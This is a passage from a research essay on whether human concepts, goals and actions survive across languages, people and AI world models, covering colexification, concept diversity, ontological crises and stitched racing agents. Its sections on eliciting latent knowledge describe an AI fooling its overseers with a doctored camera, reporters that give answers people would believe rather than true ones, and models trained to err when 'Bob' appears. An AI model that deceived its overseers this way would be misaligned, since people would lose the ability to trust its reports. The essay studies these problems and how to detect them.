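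### Feelings that share a word

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of evidence, colexification, to study emotions in 2,474 languages. A language colexifies two concepts when it uses one word for both. Persian, for example, has a word that covers both grief and regret. If many languages in a family colexify the same two emotions, their speakers probably regard the emotions as similar.

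The resulting networks differed considerably between language families, and families from nearby regions had more similar networks. But every family separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. These two distinctions resemble Osgood's evaluation and activity.

For mental states, this supports two common axes and much local variation around them. A robot could learn from two axes that its owner is upset, but not whether the owner is grieving or sorry. The axes provide even less information about goals, because a grieving person and a remorseful one may want different things. The study did not cover actions. Thompson and colleagues also point out a weakness of colexification, which is that it records that a word has two senses but not how often people use each one.

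### Several penguins in one language

Even people who share a language may not share the same concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals or ten politicians. Each participant answered 36 questions about one target, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

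The researchers then grouped participants by their answers, adding a group only when it explained enough of the differences to justify the extra complexity. They also allowed for inconsistency in each person's own answers. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups have only one member, there are probably more groups to find. For example, if a sample has ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the simplest form of the method would give an estimate of about 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, or 14 in all. The refined form they used gave estimates of up to about 50 versions for some words. They summarise the findings as at least ten to thirty versions of common nouns. The chance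 that two random people had the same version was between 14 and 70 per cent for animals, and between 13 and 33 per cent for politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers of versions were similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of that disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

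Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent and fell as low as 33 per cent for some concepts. With two possible answers, random pairs of people should agree at least about half the time even if everyone guesses, so the lower values can't be simple rates of agreement.

A more important limit is that the groups differ in judgements of similarity, not necessarily in what the words refer to. Someone who thinks penguins are like chickens and someone who thinks they are like whales will usually point to the same bird. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, but disagree mostly about odd shapes. People will therefore usually agree on what counts as "a cup", but may disagree on what counts as "something like a cup".

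People also don't notice the differences. Participants guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, even when hardly anyone did. If a robot asks its owner whether an instruction is clear, the owner will usually say yes, even if the robot understands it differently.

### An average that fits nobody

Pooling people's judgements can hide such differences. Suppose half of a group compares kitchen objects by what they are for and the other half by what they are made of. Each person judges how far apart three objects are:

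| Pair | Judged by use | Judged by material | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China cup and tin mug | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| China cup and china plate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tin mug and china plate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages fit on a line with the cup halfway between the mug and the plate, but nobody in the group sees the objects that way. If researchers ask whether the cup is more like the mug or the plate, each member is certain, but the answers split evenly, so together they look like the answers of one undecided person.

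The THINGS axes come from choices of this kind, pooled across people. Disagreement among those choices limits how well the axes can predict them. Some of it may come from stable differences between people, but we can't distinguish those from carelessness once the choices are pooled.

Language models learn from text by many people, so it is unclear whose meanings they learn. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT models' answers with survey answers from many countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). In one task, people chose which two of three items to pair, such as tea, coffee and a cup. Tea goes with coffee by category and with the cup by use. The models' choices were closest to those of people in Western countries, who tend to pair by category. Newer models may do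 better. But if most models learn from much the same writers, their agreement with one another could partly reflect those writers rather than humanity in general.

### One frame with personal weights

People cooperate well despite differences in what they mean by words. In an experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), one person described 12 abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. The describers needed about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 by the sixth, because each pair had settled on its own names. The pairs could do this without starting from a shared vocabulary for the figures because they had the same figures in front of them and could correct each other. But correction only repairs misunderstandings that someone notices, and a robot that acts for hours without supervision may not be corrected in time.

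Psychologists have a formal version of this compromise, in which everyone shares the same axes but gives them different importance. In the model of J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang (1970), the distance between items i and j for person k is

dₖ(i, j)² = Σᵣ wₖᵣ (xᵢᵣ − xⱼᵣ)²

where xᵢᵣ is item i's position on axis r and wₖᵣ is the weight that person k gives to that axis. In the kitchen example there are two axes, use and material. One half of the group has weights of 1 and 0, the other half has 0 and 1, and the model reproduces both sets of judgements exactly.

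Differences between people also help to fix the axes. One person's distances can be described equally well after the axes are rotated, but the distances of several people who weight the axes differently usually cannot. For example, if we turn the two axes by 45 degrees, the cup and the mug differ on both, so no weights can put them at the same point without putting everything there.

The weights work much like a printer's colour profile. They have to be set for each new person, using that person's answers to some questions, but the shared axes stay the same. The scheme fails when people differ in more than how much weight they give each axis. For example, if one person counts peppermint as tea and another does not, no weighting will reconcile them unless one of the axes already separates peppermint from tea.

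The existing data don't show how far such a scheme would go. In the similarity experiment by Marti and colleagues, each person judged only one target, so we don't know whether someone who compares finches by appearance also compares kettles that way. In a better study, researchers would ask the same people, in several languages, about many objects, actions and goals. They would estimate each person's weights from some of the answers and predict the rest, taking how consistently people answer as the upper limit on accuracy.

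If adjusting a few weights per person came close to that limit for speakers of every language, one shared set of axes would be enough. If each language or group needed its own axes, human meaning would be a family of spaces, and anyone giving an external description would have to state which space it uses. The participants should also judge outcomes, such as whether peppermint tea in a glass counts as the cup of tea someone asked for. People whose similarity judgements differ may still accept the same outcomes, and agreement on outcomes is what matters for a robot carrying out an order.

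## Whether goals and actions survive a change of world model

A robot can carry out an order only if it can recognise the outcome in its own model of the world, and that model may change as the robot learns. "Bring me the cup" specifies where one lasting object should end up. If more training gives the robot a better model made of surfaces, forces and heat, the order is still the same, but the new model has no lasting object for it to apply to.

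An agent's utility function gives each possible state a number for how desirable it is, and the programmers write it in terms of the agent's original ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the function may be undefined there. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but the agent might switch to a quantum model that has no atoms among its basic terms.

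Programmers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't depend on the agent's ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the temperature of the room, not the thermometer's reading, and an agent with a goal about readings may tamper with the thermometer.

### From four cells to five

De Blanc's method applies to models with a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The method looks for a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into probabilities for several old states. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which gives each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

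To find φ, de Blanc adds a function in the opposite direction, ψ, and requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Someone should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. Sensor readings should match too. A program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as it can:

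Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, A contains the probabilities of each reading in each state, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states.

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program and the resulting utilities, both for this goal and for the goal of standing in the third of the four cells.

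| New cell | Old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent will go to the fifth cell, so its original goal survives. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, but acknowledges that someone might argue for the fourth cell because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

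The translation can't be exact, because the old model has too few cells. For example, if the agent moves right from the new second cell, it reaches the third, but prediction through the old model gives the third cell a probability of 28 per cent and the fourth 72 per cent.

This matters for the other goal, "the third of four cells", which could mean two steps from the left end, now the third cell, or one step from the right end, now the fourth. The program assigns the third cell half as much utility as the fourth. The lower utility reflects ambiguity in the goal rather than ordinary uncertainty about the world. The agent could count its steps and know for certain that it is in the third cell, but it would still have no way to find out whether that is the cell its programmers wanted, so they have to decide.

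A perfect match can also leave more than one translation to choose from, because the method uses only the structure of the two models and ignores how anyone has labelled the states. For example, a cup might be in one of two closed boxes, with a button that moves it to the other box. The robot's sensors give the same reading either way. A translation that swaps the boxes scores exactly as well as one that doesn't, so a robot told to leave the cup in the left-hand box might end up with the right-hand box as its goal. The square of four concepts has the same ambiguity, because it can be turned or flipped without changing any distance.

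De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It could therefore work for a robot that revises its own model, but not for a pair of systems where one has cameras and arms and the other reads only text.

### Values defined inside a person's model

De Blanc's programmers at least understand the original ontology, because they wrote it. When an ordinary person asks for something, the original ontology is the one in the person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own world models. People infer that there are trees, cars and other people from what reaches their eyes and ears, and they care about these inferred things.

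Wentworth represents a person as an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the person's model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. For example, a host who wants a guest to enjoy the tea cares about the guest's actual enjoyment, so u depends partly on things the host cannot see. But u does not depend on a complete physical description of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Some variables in X may also describe things that do not exist. A person could sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an AI with an accurate model of the world would have no variable for their happiness.

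An AI meant to help a person will make that person's mistakes if it plans with their world model, but the things they care about may be undefined in a better one.

The obvious ways of learning what people want don't remove the difficulty. An AI could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask which they prefer. But people won't object to a genocide that the pictures don't show, and the AI may conclude that they mind mass killing only when it appears in the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they would have to predict the consequences with their own models, and the model of someone from a premodern society wouldn't include genetic engineering. Observing people's choices wouldn't reveal everything they value either, because they can care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

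Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree provides information about others. "Tree" therefore probably refers to something that very different minds could find, while "ghost" does not. What is missing is a general way to tell which of a person's variables correspond to something in the world, and to what. (Natural latents are a later attempt to supply one.)

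This limits what an external description of goals can achieve. The goal "my guest is happy" mentions no AI model, but what it refers to may depend on a person's flawed model of the world. This dependence hardly matters for a cup of tea, because the guest, the host and the robot can all inspect the cup.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if a person's variables correspond to something in an AI's model, someone still has to get the AI to report on them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A trained network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out actions whose forecasts look good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan may look good only because it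 ends with a fake diamond or a doctored camera.

If the predictor can forecast what a doctored camera will show, its internal state must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, which uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training examples have to be simple enough for people to know the right answer.

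The predictor might have a variable for every position in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that finds the position containing the diamond and maps it to whichever of the person's options covers it, much as φ mapped new cells to old ones. They call this reporter a direct translator. The reporter they fear is a human simulator, which uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

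| What happens | Camera image | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | empty pedestal | "no" | "no" |
| A skilled thief takes it and doctors the camera | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

Training can include only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. If the people labeling the examples sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator will score higher, because it reproduces those mistakes.

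Extra cameras would help against simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A capable enough AI might find plans that fool every camera, and owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues also accept that it is unrealistic to assume the predictor works as a tidy network of variables linked by probabilities. They reply that a training method that fails in a simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. That argument is reasonable if one wants a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real training would produce the human simulator.

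### Rewarding honest answers and finding hidden ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI receives weather reports with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers reward it for answering questions about these measurements correctly. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. An honest agent would give its best estimate, but another agent might give whichever answer the developers would judge to be true. The reward cannot distinguish the two agents because it can depend only on what the developers observe.

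Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every change in the environment, such as a wind gauge that jams and always reads zero. They prove that if a training method does not favour some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation, even when every evaluation during training is correct. Training methods that rely only on feedback about behaviour therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent. Such methods might still work most of the time, and the result does not rule out methods that use an agent's internal states.

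Experiments have mostly followed that last route. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained language models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, on prompts without "Bob". According to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment, the probes could recover the correct answer even when "Bob" was present and the model answered wrongly. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers often tracked the model's knowledge independently of its output.

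These probes behaved like direct translators, which is encouraging. But the researchers already knew the answers to the questions, and the models had learned from human text, so they probably contained concepts close to the human ones. The experiment shows that a model can represent a correct answer internally while giving a wrong one, but it doesn't test a model whose variables are foreign to the person asking.

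*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews this and similar work and concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. It proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, whereas some earlier methods trained a separate decoder to interpret internal states. All of these methods have to generalise from cases that people can check to cases they can't, which is where the two reporters in the vault give different answers.

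### Electrons, chairs and effort

Alignment researchers disagree about how different an AI's variables will be from human concepts. On one pessimistic view, the mismatch depends on the subject. An AI that predicts the natural world well could easily have something like the concept of an electron. Concepts of affordances, meaning what one can do with a thing, should match less well, and concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works should match worst.

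"Chair" shows why affordances are harder. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats look quite different but belong together because one person can sit on each. A system without a body might sort furniture differently and still predict equally well how it falls or burns. "Easy to understand" belongs to the last group because it depends on how much effort a text takes a human reader, although it seems to describe the text itself. An AI might classify problems by which method solves them and have no single notion of effort. On this view, human values also belong in the last group, because so many of them concern people's own experiences.

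Defenders of natural abstractions expect much more overlap, at least for everyday concepts. They can accept that an AI wouldn't think of its own work in terms of effort. But an AI that has to predict people needs some concept of what they find hard and what they want. It would then represent many of the concepts that depend on how humans function as facts about humans.

This reply seems right for any system that learns from human behaviour, including every large language model, but it has two limits. An AI can represent what people want without pursuing it. The values people claim also often differ from the ones they act on. A good predictor of people would probably represent both, so whoever gives it a goal would still have to choose between them.

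The mathematics behind natural abstractions has been worked out for clusters of similar objects, but not yet for actions. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* also sketches a model for nouns and verbs about rigid bodies, such as a falling teacup, but describes the sketch as "more handwavy" and as having large gaps. The model would need to be extended to cover even "pour", since tea isn't rigid, and extended further to cover "want". *The Pragmascope Idea* suggests testing the theory by training two networks of different designs on the same data and translating their internal concepts between them. This would be a useful start, but networks trained on the same data are the most likely to agree.

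### Goals written in pure mathematics

Advocates of formal-goal alignment would rather avoid translation. They argue that a goal defined by a concept inside an AI's model may break when the model changes, and that a powerful AI will change its model repeatedly as it improves itself. They want to write the goal entirely in mathematics, so that no AI has to interpret human words. A computer with unlimited processing power could in principle work out which actions best meet this goal, and engineers would then build an AI that does this well enough with limited processing power.

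A purely mathematical goal survives a change of world model. "Find a prime number with more than a million digits" means the same to any system that can do arithmetic, whether or not it represents physical objects such as cups. A goal about physical objects can also be written formally, in a planner's notation or as a scoring program, but it relies on predicates such as contains(cup, tea), and someone has to specify when those predicates are true of a real kitchen.

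The objection is that a goal about people must also be connected to the world. A formula can describe many possible worlds, so something in it must pick out this one and the people in it. The plan calls for actions that pursue the goal in the worlds we probably inhabit, which requires a mathematical description of those worlds. If that description omits something important about physics, the formula may pick out the wrong thing or nothing, which would be an ontological crisis in the goal's own definition.

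The advocates' leading candidate, the question-answer counterfactual interval, keeps such connections to a minimum. A person receives a question in one computer file and later saves an answer in another. The goal depends on what the answer would have been if the first file had held a different question. The formula must identify these two files within a mathematical description of the universe and specify what would have followed if the first had been different. It doesn't have to define tea or happiness, because the person supplies that content. Identifying two files is much easier than defining everything people care about, and a long random file is unlikely to occur twice by accident. But the formula still needs a pointer to the world, and an error in that pointer would affect everything the AI did.

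### Stitched racing agents

Maiorca describes an experiment that varies the appearance of a world, the task and the available actions. The agents drive a car around a track in a video game, using only the images on the screen. Each agent has an encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into an action. The researchers trained agents separately and then joined one agent's encoder to another's controller without further training.

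Some agents learned with green, red or blue grass, and some with a more distant camera. The tasks were normal driving, slow driving, driving with scrambled controls, and driving without the option of doing nothing. To make the parts compatible, the researchers used relative codes, with images from the game as anchors. They matched the anchors across versions of the game by replaying the same actions on the same track in each version, or by recolouring the pixels. The encoder keeps changing during training, which would shift the anchors' vectors, so the researchers used a running average of those vectors that kept 99.9 per cent of its previous value at each step.

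The table gives the joined agents' average game scores. Agents trained as a whole with relative codes scored between 797 and 832 on normal driving.

| Task of the controller | Original coordinates, encoders from the three grass colours | Relative codes, encoders from the three grass colours | Relative codes, encoder from the distant camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving, three grass colours | −4 to 175 | 776 to 810 | 527 to 605 |
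| Slow driving | 83 to 148 | 268 to 564 | 303 |
| Scrambled controls | 106 to 138 | 781 to 804 | 594 |
| No option of doing nothing | 144 to 252 | 817 to 828 | 673 |

With relative codes, changing the colour of the grass barely lowered scores, while changing the camera lowered them considerably more. The low scores for slow driving are harder to interpret, because even an unjoined agent with relative codes scored only 624 on that task, compared with 996 for an ordinary agent. Part of the loss therefore comes from the codes rather than from joining the agents. Agents trained with randomly changing grass colours still scored near zero when the researchers joined their parts, so training on varied colours did not replace a common code.

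In the rows for scrambled controls and slow driving, the agents share a code for what is on the screen, so the results are not evidence that actions and goals transfer between agents. The controller learned its own task and its own set of actions, and it keeps both when it moves to a new encoder. The experiment shows that an encoder trained for one goal can retain the information a controller with another goal needs, at least if both goals involve staying on the same kind of track, but it does not compare how two agents represent a goal.

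The world model hardly changed either. Every version of the game had the same car, the same physics and images that the researchers could match frame by frame. De Blanc's extra cell would be harder to handle, because some moments in the new corridor would have no exact counterpart in the old one, and so no obvious anchor.

The larger comparisons of models on pictures, captions and passages of text don't fill this gap, because none of them scored goals, values or actions separately from objects. Two models could agree about where "cup" belongs and still differ over "help", "promise" or "wait until I'm ready", and these studies would not have detected the difference. The closest evidence comes from people. Verbs align poorly between human languages, which is weak evidence that actions match less well than things.
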